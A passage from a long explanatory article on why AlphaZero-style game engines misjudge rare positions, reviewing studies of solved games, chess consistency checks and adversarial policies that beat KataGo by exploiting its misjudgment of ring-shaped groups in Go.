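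In the artificial games, Boige and colleagues made fewer passes over the data because too many updates made learning less stable. Similarly, Ostrovski and colleagues found that extra training on the same data hurt their passive agents.

The reason AVI's values were more accurate is also uncertain, because the two methods learned from different games. AVI played 30% of its moves at random in Connect Four and Hex, or about a dozen in a full-length Connect Four game, which could have given it much better coverage of bad moves and the replies to them. AlphaZero also explored, by adding noise to its search and choosing moves in proportion to their visit counts, but it probably reached a different range of positions. The main test positions came from random play, which may have favoured AVI because it trained on more random moves. AVI's values were also at least competitive with AlphaZero's on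 Connect Four positions from a solver that sometimes moved at random.

A random blunder changes the result of an AlphaZero game and therefore the target for every earlier position. In AVI, the target assumes the best move even if the program then plays a random one, so AVI can explore widely without basing its targets on weaker play. The solver's values also assume perfect play, which is what AVI's targets aim for, while AlphaZero's targets come from its own imperfect training games. Part of AlphaZero's measured error may therefore arise because it was trained to predict the results of those games rather than the results of perfect play.

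One could separate these explanations by training one value head on each kind of target, using the same set of games for both. If the bootstrapped values were still more accurate, coverage could not be the reason. The study by Boige and colleagues shows that bootstrapping can work well in self-play, but not that it would work on a fixed dataset.

Exploration of this kind may not be enough in larger games. In Connect Four, each move offers up to seven options and 30% of moves are random, so the chance that random choices produce a plan requiring five particular moves by one player is about one in 7 million. In 9-by-9 Go, with 82 options and the 15% random moves that Boige and colleagues used, the chance is about one in 50 trillion. They did not test chess or full-sized Go, and they warn that AVI might miss rare strategies.

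### Which parts of the offline failure carry over

Value heads trained on game results share the lack of data behind extrapolation error, but mostly avoid the process that spreads it.

| Part of the offline failure | Value head trained on self-play results |
|---|---|
| No data constrain the value of an unseen state | Carries over fully |
| A wrong value enters the targets of earlier states | Does not occur with game results, but can occur with search values |
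| The maximum favours overrated actions | Absent from the value targets, but still affects the choice of moves |
| Values and targets drive each other upward without limit | Does not occur with game results |
| The learner cannot test overrated actions | Self-play tests many of them until training ends |

Bootstrapping is therefore a poor explanation for a large error in KataGo's main value head. That head makes limited use of search values, and the study by Boige and colleagues suggests that even full bootstrapping can produce accurate values in games with alternating turns.

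Self-play adds a problem that the offline account does not include, because both players can make the same mistakes. A misjudged position can appear in thousands of training games and seem well covered by count, even though none of those games contains the one reply that would reveal its true value.

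## Where value errors lie when the right answer is known

In a solved game, a program can compute the result of perfect play from any position, so researchers can check a value head against correct answers instead of self-play results, which may be wrong. These checks have found large errors, mostly in positions that rarely or never came up in training. But those positions may also be harder to judge, and only some of the experiments separate the effect of rarity from the effect of difficulty.

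### Every position in tic-tac-toe

In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues trained AlphaZero on 500,000 games of tic-tac-toe and compared its value estimates with the outcome of perfect play from every legal position. Using search, the program quickly learned to draw against a perfect opponent, the best possible result.

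Its value head was much less reliable. Grupen and colleagues measured the error as the squared difference between the estimate and the correct value, so it ranges from 0 to 4. The error cannot exceed 1 if the correct result is a draw, so an error above 1 means the network predicted a loss in a won position or a win in a lost one. The errors formed noticeable clusters above 1 and above 3.5. In a won position, an error above 3.5 means the estimate was below −0.87, a confident prediction of a loss.

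The error was highest in positions that the program had rarely or never visited in training. The average generalisation error was 1.44. A network that always returned 0 would have had an average error of at most 1, so reverting to that constant would have given more accurate values.

A program with such a value head can still play perfectly, partly because good play avoids most positions where the value head is wrong. Search also corrects many errors near the end of the game. The program ran 25 simulations per move, and at most 15 positions can follow when three squares are empty, so the search can reach every possible ending and use the true results.

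In some positions, the policy head chose the winning move while the value head wrongly predicted a loss. AlphaZero's loss function doesn't require the two heads to agree. But *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports that the program played considerably worse when it picked its moves straight from the policy head, without search. Perfect results with search are therefore little evidence that either head is accurate.

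### Larger solved games

Grupen and colleagues could not check every position in 4-by-4 tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, so they looked for errors in parts of the game that training had probably missed. To reach these, they had a trained AlphaZero play 100,000 games against itself, always making the move that its search rated least promising. They then collected every endgame position with a value error above 1.

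The researchers kept only positions with errors above 1, so the average errors had to be above 1 too. They found 10,241 such positions in 4-by-4 tic-tac-toe, with an average error of 2.63, and 52,768 in Connect Four, with an average of 2.36. Large errors were therefore numerous, but these counts don't show what share of positions had them.

Kong and colleagues, whose study of Connect Four and Chomp compared AlphaZero's moves with a solver's, also tested positions that they had generated by random legal moves:

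| Game | Correct moves in AlphaZero's own games | Correct moves in randomly generated positions |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 1,700 of 2,165 (78.5%) | 33 of 56 (58.9%) |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | 487 of 800 (60.9%) | 17 of 34 (50.0%) |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | 484 of 1,021 (47.4%) | 14 of 35 (40.0%) |

AlphaZero did worse in the random positions in all three cases, but the samples are small. In Connect Four, with 56 positions, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the drop is probably real. In Chomp the margins are 16 or 17 points, and both differences could be due to chance. The version trained with the solver's advice shows no consistent pattern. On the larger Chomp board it chose correctly on all 793 winning turns of its own games but in only 29 of 35 random positions. On the smaller board it was right in all 34 random positions but on 95% of winning turns in its own games.

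A wrong move is also an imperfect sign of a wrong value. A network that overrates every move by the same amount still picks the best one, while a tiny error can reverse the order of two moves of nearly equal value. The policy head can also cause mistakes by keeping the search away from a good move.

The games provide an estimate of how often results mislabel positions. On the 10-by-11 Chomp board, the player to move was in a lost position 484 times and still won the game in 21 of those cases, or 4%. The opposite error, where a player in a won position goes on to lose, must have been much more common. The games contained 1,505 positions, and because the players alternate, at least about 750 of them belonged to the eventual loser. Only 463 of those were lost positions, so at least about 290 were won positions, close to 30% of all the won positions in these games. A value head trained on such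 games would receive −1 as the target for each of them, although the correct value is +1.

### A rare capture in Go

Nobody has solved full-sized Go, but solvers can prove the answers to some local problems. In a life-and-death problem, one player tries to make a group live and the other tries to capture it. In *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go*, Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined seven problems that their programs had solved. The programs combine an AlphaZero-style network with a search that continues until it finds a proof.

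Three of the problems involve *ishinoshita* or something close to it. In this pattern, a player lets the opponent capture several stones, then plays in the space they leave behind to capture stones in return. The network badly misjudged positions in two of these problems. In one, Black is proven to live by ishinoshita, but the network gave White a value of 0.99 at one point in the solution and gave Black −0.61 in the next position. Both values wrongly indicate that White is winning.

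In the other problem, White lives by sacrificing three stones in the corner. After White's correct first move, the network gave Black a value of 0.99. The search gradually lowered this to −0.95, which matches the proof. The faster program took about 23,000 positions to solve the problem, and the slower one took 251,000. Training used only 400 simulations per move, so the self-play games may often have missed the sacrifice.

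Shih and colleagues suggest that the network misjudged these positions because patterns such as ishinoshita were too rare in its training data, but they did not count how often the patterns occurred. They also describe the first problem as difficult even for experienced players, so difficulty could explain that error just as well. The network was small and had trained on 2,946 life-and-death problems instead of whole games. A strong amateur player picked the seven problems, some for their unusual patterns, so we can't tell from them how often the network makes such errors.

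### Equivalent chess positions

Some errors are easy to prove even without a solver. If a chess position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board does not change the game. An engine that gives the original and the transformed position different values must be wrong about at least one of them. If the values differ by 0.5, at least one is off by 0.25 or more.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this idea to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Besides rotating and mirroring boards, they swapped the two players' pieces, which should leave the value for the player to move unchanged. They also compared the values before and after a forced move, where the player has no choice, and before and after the engine's recommended move. The engine examined 400 positions for each evaluation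 and gave values from −1 to 1.

| Test | Pairs or groups tested | Difference above 0.25 | Difference above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or mirrored board | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Players swapped | 400,000 | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large inconsistencies were rare, but some were extreme. In one example, rotating or mirroring the board changed a player's estimated chance of winning by 69 percentage points. The engine can also be consistently wrong, so it may make more errors than these figures show.

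Search hid most of the network's inconsistency. When Fluri and colleagues allowed only one position per evaluation, 3.2% of the recommended moves changed the value by more than 0.5, about a hundred times as many as with 400 positions. More search helped further, but slowly. Going from 400 to 3,200 positions reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

Large failures were most common on the rotated and mirrored boards, which were also the least natural positions in the study. The researchers generated these boards at random because master games rarely reach positions without pawns, while the other tests used middlegame positions from master games. The result fits the idea that unfamiliar positions cause errors, but this test also gave the engine more chances to fail, because each random board had seven transformed versions and the researchers recorded the largest difference among them.

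They then replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered the boards with the largest inconsistencies and kept the most inconsistent results. The algorithm found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. As with the image classifiers described earlier, the error rate depends heavily on whether the inputs were chosen by searching for errors.

Perfect play is equally complicated in two equivalent positions, so difficulty cannot explain why an engine gives them different values. Comparing them could therefore test the effect of rarity directly. If the network saw one orientation more often in training, its estimate for that orientation should be more accurate. Fluri and colleagues did not count the orientations in Leela's training games, so their results do not show whether this is the case.

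### Changing what the engine trains on

Rarity and difficulty are hard to separate because both can vary from one position to the next, so a correlation between rarity and error could partly reflect difficulty. Haque (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared Leela's moves with tables of perfect play for chess endgames of three to five pieces, and related the network's strength to both the depth of the positions and the sample size. One way to separate rarity from difficulty is to keep the test positions the same and change only how often the engine trains on them.

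Grupen and colleagues trained a version of AlphaZero that started every game from a random legal position. It had almost no errors above 3, whereas standard AlphaZero had them in about 4% of positions. The positions were equally difficult for both versions, so this is strong evidence that a lack of training visits caused the most confident mistakes. The result also shows that AlphaZero can learn the correct values in tic-tac-toe when its games cover the positions. However, the policy and value heads still often disagreed, and the method does not scale to larger games.

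They also proposed a remedy, VISA-VIS, that makes two changes to training:

- **VISA** takes each position from a training game and evaluates its rotated, mirrored and colour-swapped versions. It adds the version whose value differs most from the original's to the training data, with the result reversed if the colours have changed.
- **VIS** makes the program choose some of its moves with the value head alone, by evaluating the position after each legal move. A move's probability is proportional to exp(v), where v is the value of the resulting position.

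VISA reduced value error when used alone. Its rotated positions are exactly as hard as the originals, so this again suggests that the error comes from the training data. VIS was meant to make the two heads agree, but it also adds a lot of exploration, so its benefit may come largely from better coverage. Since v lies between −1 and 1, the best move can be at most about 7.4 times as likely as the worst. If one of five moves has a value of 1 and the rest have −1, VIS picks the best move only 65% of the time.

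Together, the two changes lowered the generalisation error in tic-tac-toe from 1.44 to 0.64 and reduced the share of positions with errors above 3 to 0.6%. On the positions collected from the larger games, the average error fell from 2.63 to 1.20 in 4-by-4 tic-tac-toe and from 2.36 to 1.29 in Connect Four. The results for the larger games probably exaggerate the improvement. The researchers had selected those positions because standard AlphaZero misjudged them, so almost any differently trained network would probably do somewhat better on them.

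Go-Exploit, the method that starts self-play from stored positions, offers a more practical version of random starts. Trudeau and Bowling tested four variants, which won 59–64% of their Connect Four games and 64–67% of their 9-by-9 Go games against standard AlphaZero at the end of training. They visited more distinct positions late in the game. They also predicted the results of their own games better:

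| Positions | AlphaZero's value loss | Go-Exploit's value loss, four variants |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, reached in play | 0.196 | 0.151–0.170 |
| Connect Four, examined by the search | 0.161 | 0.108–0.136 |
| 9-by-9 Go, reached in play | 0.293 | 0.214–0.241 |
| 9-by-9 Go, examined by the search | 0.244 | 0.165–0.179 |

Go-Exploit did better even though the test games all began from the normal starting position, as all of AlphaZero's training games had, so AlphaZero should have had good coverage of them. This suggests that some of the improvement came from having more independent results, since Go-Exploit completed about twice as many games for the same amount of training. The loss also measures agreement with each program's own results, not with perfect play, so a program with more predictable games will score better.

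Later results were less favourable to Go-Exploit. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) notes that Go-Exploit treats all stored positions equally, and proposes returning more often to those where the program's regret is high. Across 9-by-9 Go, 10-by-10 Othello and 11-by-11 Hex, this method averaged 77 Elo points (the rating scale used in chess) above AlphaZero and 89 above Go-Exploit. Go-Exploit was therefore about 12 points weaker than AlphaZero on average, an expected score of roughly 48% against it. More varied starting positions don't always make an engine stronger, and which positions it practises also seems to matter.

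*Diversifying AI* (2023) describes an experiment with chess puzzles that AlphaZero had misjudged. In one of them, devised by Roger Penrose, White can draw by moving the king between white squares. After self-play that started from the puzzles, the value head correctly rated the right moves as draws and the wrong ones as losses, even without search. The puzzles had not changed, so the additional data must have made the difference. But the researchers tested the engine on the same positions it had trained on, so this result does not show that it would correctly evaluate similar positions it had never seen.

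### Positions that are rare but easy

Another way to distinguish between the explanations is to find positions where they make opposite predictions. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) ranked positions by how often they occurred in AlphaZero's games. The frequencies roughly followed Zipf's law, under which the thousandth most common position occurs about a thousandth as often as the most common one.

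In Connect Four, the value head's error relative to a solver's answers tended to increase as positions became rarer, even though the solver needed much less time for the rarer positions. The most common positions are close to the start of the game and are the hardest for a solver, because so many continuations remain. If difficulty caused the errors, the value head should have done worst on these common positions. Networks of different sizes showed the same trend, and larger ones were more accurate overall.

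This is good evidence that rarity has an effect, but a solver's computing time may not measure how hard a position is for a network. In a crowded endgame, a solver can quickly work through the few moves left, while a network has to evaluate the position without looking ahead, and the result may depend on a single square.

Oware, a game in which players move seeds around a board and capture them, shows the pattern more sharply. Its games branch out and then converge again, because few seeds remain at the end. The hundred or so most common positions are all openings, but from about rank 164, more than 80% are from late in the game. Around that rank, the value loss of all but the largest networks rose abruptly, in some cases tenfold, although search can evaluate most of these late positions easily. For Oware, Neumann and Gros measured the loss against self-play results, which are fairly reliable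 so close to the end.

These late positions were in the data but were less common than the openings, and smaller networks apparently used most of their capacity on the openings. This resembles the training mismatch described earlier, in which a network fits common cases at the expense of rare ones. The larger Oware networks evaluated the late positions better but the openings worse, and beyond a certain size they also played worse. During training, the largest network first learned the openings and then partly forgot them. So even for positions that are common in the data, the error can depend on the network's size and on what else the network has to learn.

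## How an opponent steers a Go engine into misjudged positions

A rare value error hardly affects an engine's training loss, but it can decide every game against an opponent who knows how to reach the misjudged positions. Suppose that in one training position out of 2,000 the value head returns +1, a certain win, and the player to move then loses. The squared error is (−1 − 1)² = 4, so these positions add 4/2,000 = 0.002 to AlphaZero's average loss. That error is four times the error for a balanced position, which is 1 even when the network gives the ideal value of 0, because the result is always +1 or −1. KataGo's cross-entropy loss penalizes such mistakes only slightly more, with a loss of 4.6 for a wrong prediction made with 99% confidence and 0.69 for a balanced position.

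Ordinary games rarely expose such an error. Suppose games last 200 moves and one game in 500 contains a run of 50 misjudged positions. An engine that loses only those games wins 99.8% of the time, but it loses every game to an opponent who can always bring about such a run. The opponent may need many attempts to learn how to do this. If each plan has an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of working, trying 100 plans gives about a 5% chance of finding a good one, and trying 10,000 gives about a 99% chance.

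A Go engine's search selects for errors because it favours overestimated values, as does the maximum in Q-learning. The opponent steers toward positions that it goes on to win. Games therefore drift toward positions that the engine overrates, since both players will enter them. Underrated positions are less useful to the opponent because the engine avoids them, although avoiding them can make the engine miss a good move.

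Choosing the action with the highest estimated value depends only on the estimates, so it picks overrated actions by accident. An opponent that learns from the results of its games selects for errors in the engine's estimates.

### Training against a frozen engine

If one player's policy never changes, that player is effectively part of the environment, and the game becomes a task for a single learner. The best policy in this task is a best response to the fixed player. Timbers, Bard and colleagues used this fact in *Approximate Exploitability* (2022) to attack a replica of AlphaZero in Go. Their program learned much as AlphaZero does, but on the replica's turns its search took moves from the replica's policy head.

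The attack targeted two engines, each using 800 simulations per move. One had trained its value head on game results, and the other on bootstrapped targets that looked 25 steps ahead. The bootstrapped engine won about 77% of the games between the two, but it lost to the attack in about 40% of games, compared with about 20% for the engine trained on game results. The stronger engine therefore appeared more exploitable. However, the attack had limited training, so its win rates are lower bounds, and a better attack could reverse the order.

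The attack improved greatly when its training began against a victim using a single simulation and increased the number to 800 in stages. Timbers and colleagues report a win rate of around 90% with this curriculum. Wang and colleagues report 90% against the victim without search and 65% against it at 800 simulations. They estimate that the victim with 800 simulations played at a level between that of a top-300 human player and slightly above that of the best human. Wang and colleagues could not test the replica themselves because DeepMind had not released it.

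The adversary that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. The adversary started from random weights and learned only from its own turns, so that it would not learn to imitate KataGo.

The adversary's search also used the victim's policy head to predict the victim's moves. Suppose a plan fails against one defence. A strong player would nearly always find that defence, but the victim's policy head gives it a probability of 1%. A search that assumed strong replies would reject the plan. The adversary's search includes the defence in only about 1% of lines, so it rates the plan highly.

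This model is nearly exact for a victim that plays without search, but it underestimates one that searches. A recursive version runs the victim's own search at each of the victim's turns in the tree. It predicts the victim much better, but multiplies the adversary's computation by the victim's number of visits.

A randomly initialized adversary would lose almost every game against the final KataGo, so it first trained against much weaker networks from KataGo's history. It advanced to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a threshold, and later stages raised the victim's search to 131,072 visits. The adversary's network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the final victim's, and needed about a fiftieth of the computation per position.

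### Winning by a premature pass

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. The adversary secures one corner and scatters a few stones through the much larger area KataGo controls. Human players would agree that those stones were dead and remove them. Under the computer rules, however, empty regions that border both colours score for neither player. KataGo passes before capturing the stones, the adversary passes too, and the game ends with the adversary ahead.

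KataGo had trained under these rules. Its creator estimated that games played under them, or under versions with differences that should not matter here, made up between a few percent and 20% of its training data. The researchers had switched off KataGo's optional features for human-style play.

In a sample of 250 games, the victim passed and lost 247 times, yet after its last move its value head always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%. The network also predicted that it would win by 134.5 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by an average of 86. The adversary's value head estimated the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6%, close to the actual 98.8%. A neural network can therefore learn to predict the results of these games if it trains on them.

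An engine without search chooses moves with its policy head, so the value head's error did not directly cause the pass. But the two heads share most of their layers, so both may have failed for the same reason.

A small amount of search defeated this attack. At 8 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, or to 88% with the recursive search. At 16 visits, the recursive version won only 8% of games, and from 32 visits on the attack no longer worked. This is probably because a second pass ends the game, so a shallow search can reach the true result.

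The researchers then added a rule that lets KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves are inside its own secure territory. The adversary lost all 1,600 test games against this version.

### Capturing a ring of stones

Repeating the training against the defended network produced the cyclic attack, in which the adversary captures a large ring of the victim's stones. The adversary used 600 visits per move in these tests:

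| Victim | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defended network | 1 (no search) | 1,048 | 100% |
| Original network | 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| Defended network | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original network | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original network | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original network | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that without search, the victim plays like a weak professional, and that with 128 or more visits per move, it plays better than any human. At ten million visits, each move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The last two win rates come from only 50 games each and have margins of error of 11 to 12 percentage points, so the difference between them may be due to chance.

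Only the games with search show how the value head affects the victim's play.

Most games ended in a large win or a large loss for the adversary, because it either captured the ring or had given up most of the board and got nothing in return. In the sample games on the website *Adversarial policies in Go* in which the victim used search, the adversary won by 47.5 to 167.5 points and lost by 127.5 to 282.5.

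The adversary exploited other weaknesses before it settled on rings. After about 220 million training steps, it was beating the final network when that network played without search. It did so by capturing large groups that had few liberties left, and most of these groups were not rings. This almost never worked against a victim searching with 4,096 visits. The ring became the usual target at around 270 million steps, but the adversary needed nearly 500 million before it began to win consistently against a victim with search. By then its traps took more moves to complete.

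The adversary is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. On a public Go server, it played more than 2,300 games and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. In these games, the adversary still predicted its opponents' moves with KataGo's policy head, which may have put it at a disadvantage, though the researchers doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped much.

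People can also learn the attack. Another of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the same server, without help from a computer. The expert won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. The expert also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another open-source engine, at 100,000 visits each.

Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against a third engine, ELF OpenGo, far below the human's win rate. An experienced Go player, discussing the article by Gleave and colleagues, explains that the adversary had memorised specific sequences for setting up the ring against KataGo, whereas the human expert had learned the general idea. Other players have since used that idea against the engines FineArt and Sai, so the weakness is not specific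 to KataGo's weights.

### Near-certain predictions in lost games

During most of a typical lost game, the victim's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99%. It then collapsed, often one move before the adversary captured the ring.

Wang and colleagues also measured the cross-entropy loss of the victim's predictions through the game, at 4,096 visits. In games the adversary won, this loss was well above its level in ordinary self-play until about 40 to 50 moves before the end. The predictions became accurate that early because play usually continues after the capture. In some games the estimate swung back and forth before it settled. In one, it changed repeatedly between moves 248 and 272, while the players fought over a repeated capture.

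In one game that the researchers analysed in detail, the victim's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10, because the adversary had opened badly. At move 20, the adversary started a small group that looked dead by normal standards, and from move 74 it slowly surrounded the ring of victim stones around that group. The victim could have saved the ring until the adversary played move 189, and would then have won by a huge margin.

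Until the victim's last chance to save the ring, its estimate was correct assuming best play, because it had a winning position. The estimate was still wrong as a prediction of the game, because the victim was not going to make the saving move. After that chance passed, the estimate was wrong by both standards.

This second phase is short. The last chance came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in 25 games against a victim with less search, and 8.4 moves before it in 25 games against a victim with ten million visits. These games last several hundred moves, so most of the victim's near-certain predictions were wrong only because it later made a mistake.

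The short phase is enough to lose the game because the victim chooses its earlier moves by evaluating the positions they lead to. Suppose one move saves the ring and has a true value of +1, while another takes some territory, loses the ring and has a true value of −1. If the network assigns 0.98 to both resulting positions, the search has no basis for preferring the move that saves the ring.

The adversary's predictions changed more slowly and were less confident. Its value head had trained on games against this victim, some of which the victim survived. An expert looked at ten games that the adversary lost and found a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, in each. In four, the adversary missed a chance to capture it. In the other six, the victim broke out or connected to another group, mostly with moves it might have made anyway to finish a won game. The outcome was thus still uncertain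 after the adversary had set up the ring.

To locate the error inside the network, the researchers compared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, so that a ring was complete in one and broken in the other. Both positions had the same best moves and nearly the same score, and every group was equally safe in both, but many KataGo networks evaluated them very differently.

In the most closely studied pair, the activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three of the 256 channels, each covering the whole board, differed strongly. The same channels stood out in the other pairs. They did not react when the researchers moved a stone near an already broken ring, so they respond to the ring itself rather than to any small change. But the comparison rests on only a few positions, and the researchers caution that these channels may reflect a mistake that begins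 in earlier layers.

### What more search repairs

Search corrects the estimate if it reaches enough positions that the network values correctly, such as those after the capture, to change the average. If one visit in a thousand leads to a position worth −1 and the rest return 0.98, the average is still about 0.978. Once the search has found that the capture works, it sends more visits that way, so the main difficulty is reaching the capture for the first time.

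The capture is harder for a search to find the more moves the adversary needs to complete it. Suppose it takes four adversary moves and that, before the search reaches the capture, each of these moves gets a tenth of the available visits. Then about one visit in 10,000 reaches the capture, even if the search always predicts the victim's moves correctly. A search with 4,096 visits will probably miss it, while one with ten million will reach it about 1,000 times. Each additional adversary move multiplies the number of visits required by ten.

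Wang and colleagues tested the effect of search on ten positions from games that the victim had lost. In each, an expert had identified the victim's last chance to win. The victim chose the wrong move every time at 1,600 visits, and more search gave these results:

| Visits | Positions with a correct first choice |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
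| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

This fixed-position result is better evidence than the win rates are that search improves the victim's judgment. With more visits, a victim might win more often only because it builds fewer rings, or because the adversary predicts its moves less accurately. Neither explanation applies when the position is fixed.

But these positions came from an adversary that trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. The final adversary's traps were longer, as the average of 8.4 moves shows. The researchers took five positions from the final adversary's wins against a victim with a million visits and gave KataGo a billion visits for each, and it chose a losing move in all five.

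The win rates at high visit counts may also understate how exploitable the victim was. The adversary lost 9 of 50 games against a victim with a million visits, but in five of those losses it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. Its search had assumed that the victim would not look ahead. When the researchers replayed the five positions with the recursive search, the adversary found the right move in all of them. It needed to simulate only 10 of the victim's visits in two of the positions, and 100,000 in the hardest.

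### Unusual moves and targeted moves

An opponent can lead an engine into unfamiliar positions by playing strangely, but this rarely beats a strong engine. Wang and colleagues tested several fixed strategies, including playing random legal moves, mirroring the engine's moves, and playing random moves as close to the edge of the board as possible.

The edge strategy won 45% of its games as White against the original network without search, mostly because White receives extra points. Without search, an earlier KataGo network lost every game to both the edge strategy and random moves. With at least 4 visits, both networks became much harder to beat, and none of the strategies did well against the final network. The strategies failed against the defended final network even without search. Strange positions alone don't explain the adversary's success, since it won 72% of its games against a network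 using ten million visits.

Some positions expose an engine's mistakes even though no opponent could force it to reach them. Researchers built one such position by hand, in which Black wins by connecting two of its groups whenever White plays between them, but must do so many times without a mistake. When KataGo played both sides, it lost 40% of the games as Black. Go players would find the position easy, but it is unlikely to arise in a real game.

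Some attacks on other game-playing models also aim for unfamiliar positions, while others aim directly for errors. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences* (2026) studies models that generate chess games one move at a time and have no value head. One attack, taken from earlier work, plays the legal move that the model considers least likely, which leads the game away from familiar sequences. Another plays the move after which the model is most likely to produce an illegal reply. A third uses a *probe*, which predicts the board position from the model's internal activations, and plays the legal move that makes this prediction least accurate.

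The Go adversary is closer to the second and third attacks, because it had no incentive to play unusual moves unless they helped it win. Later adversaries exploited errors that do not involve rings. One used what *Adversarial policies in Go* calls a "gift attack" and won 91% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 visits.

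## How far missing data explain the misjudgments

A Go engine can keep estimating a 99% chance of winning while its opponent prepares to capture the engine's largest group. This can happen for at least four reasons. The engine's training games may have lacked such positions. It may have learned a rule that works on ordinary groups but fails on groups that form a ring. Its network's design may keep it from recognising a ring. Its search may be too shallow to find the capture. These explanations lead to different predictions, and attempts to defend KataGo have tested most of them.

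### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Which engines should fail | What should repair them |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data alone | Different engines in different ways | Training games that contain rings |
| A wrongly learned rule | Every engine that learned the rule, in the same direction | Enough varied counterexamples to make a better rule worth learning |
| A fault of convolutional networks | Convolutional engines only | Another type of network, such as a transformer |
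| Shallow search | Any engine that uses few visits | More visits |

Separately trained engines mostly agree about the value of cyclic positions, which suggests that missing data are not the whole explanation. If they were, nothing in training would determine that value, and the engines should disagree about it. David Wu, who created KataGo, entered test positions into three other engines, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged cyclic groups, as KataGo did. The adversary trained against KataGo nevertheless won few games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of Leela Zero's network, Wu attributes such differences in results to the moves each engine happens to prefer earlier in the game, since none of the engines judges cyclic groups much better than the others.

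This agreement suggests that the values are not arbitrary, but missing data could still explain the errors. The ReLU network that learned x² between −3 and 3 returned far too low a value at x = 30, and another ReLU network trained on the same range would probably also return too low a value. The gap in the data allows an error, and how the network extends the pattern it learned determines which error it makes. Reversion to a constant does not fit the Go results, because it would move estimates toward 50%, and the victims' estimates stayed above 99%.

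### Counting liberties around a ring

Wu has proposed a rule that would produce this error. KataGo's networks were convolutional at the time, so in each layer, every point on the board combined its own numbers with those of its immediate neighbours. Information about a distant stone therefore moved only one point per layer, which Wu compares to a game of telephone.

A network of this kind could learn to count a group's liberties as follows:

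1. Each stone notes the liberties right next to it.
2. It passes a count to its neighbour on one side, made up of its own liberties plus the count that arrived from the other side. It does the same in the opposite direction.
3. Later layers repeat this until the counts have travelled the length of the group.
4. Each stone adds its own liberties to the counts arriving from all directions.

The method works for lines and branching shapes because the count for each liberty can reach a given stone by only one route. On a ring there are two routes, and a count can go round again. The numbers don't include their source, so the method can't detect when a liberty has already been counted at a stone.

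Suppose a group has 20 stones and four liberties, next to the first, sixth, eleventh and sixteenth stones. The third stone has no liberties of its own, and this is the total it would arrive at:

| Steps of passing | Stones in an open line | Stones in a closed ring |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 20 | 4 | 8 |
| 40 | 4 | 16 |

The count stops at the correct total in the open line but keeps growing past it in the ring. A real network would not store exact integers like these, but its error would also make the ring look much safer than it is.

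The network should judge small rings correctly. The ring of stones around a one-point eye fits within the receptive field of a few layers and occurs in practically every game, so the network can learn to recognise it as a shape.

A correct method for large rings would have to keep track of which parts of the loop a count has already covered. That would use more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn. Wu estimates that less than 0.1% of games naturally produce a large cyclic group that isn't already safe for some other reason. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. The simple rule therefore works in more than 99.9% of games, so training does little to replace it.

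In this account, the wrong rule causes the error and determines its direction, and training never corrected it because rings are rare.

### Evidence for a wrong rule

Wu's main evidence comes from editing many positions that KataGo misjudged. When he changed a few stones so that the surrounding group no longer linked back to itself, the misjudgment went away, even if the inner group was still surrounded. It made no difference whether most of the liberties lay outside the ring or between the ring and the inner group. Wang and colleagues' pairs of complete and broken rings provide similar evidence.

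One objection was that miscounted liberties could not fully explain the misjudgments, because KataGo correctly solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this success supports the hypothesis, because if the engine handles interior liberties well until the group forms a large ring, the ring must be causing the errors.

A harder problem is that KataGo and Leela Zero both misjudge rings, even though KataGo does not have to count liberties from scratch. According to *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, KataGo receives the number of liberties at each point as part of its input, while Leela Zero receives only the stones and whose turn it is.

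Wu's comments on that study suggest an answer. Strong players care less about literal liberties than about what he calls "fighting liberties", the number of moves an opponent would realistically need to capture the group. Suppose a group has two literal liberties, one of which is an eye, and the opponent can fill the other only after connecting a stone elsewhere. Capturing the group then takes three moves. The input does not contain this number, so the network has to compute it, and it could make the same mistake on a ring.

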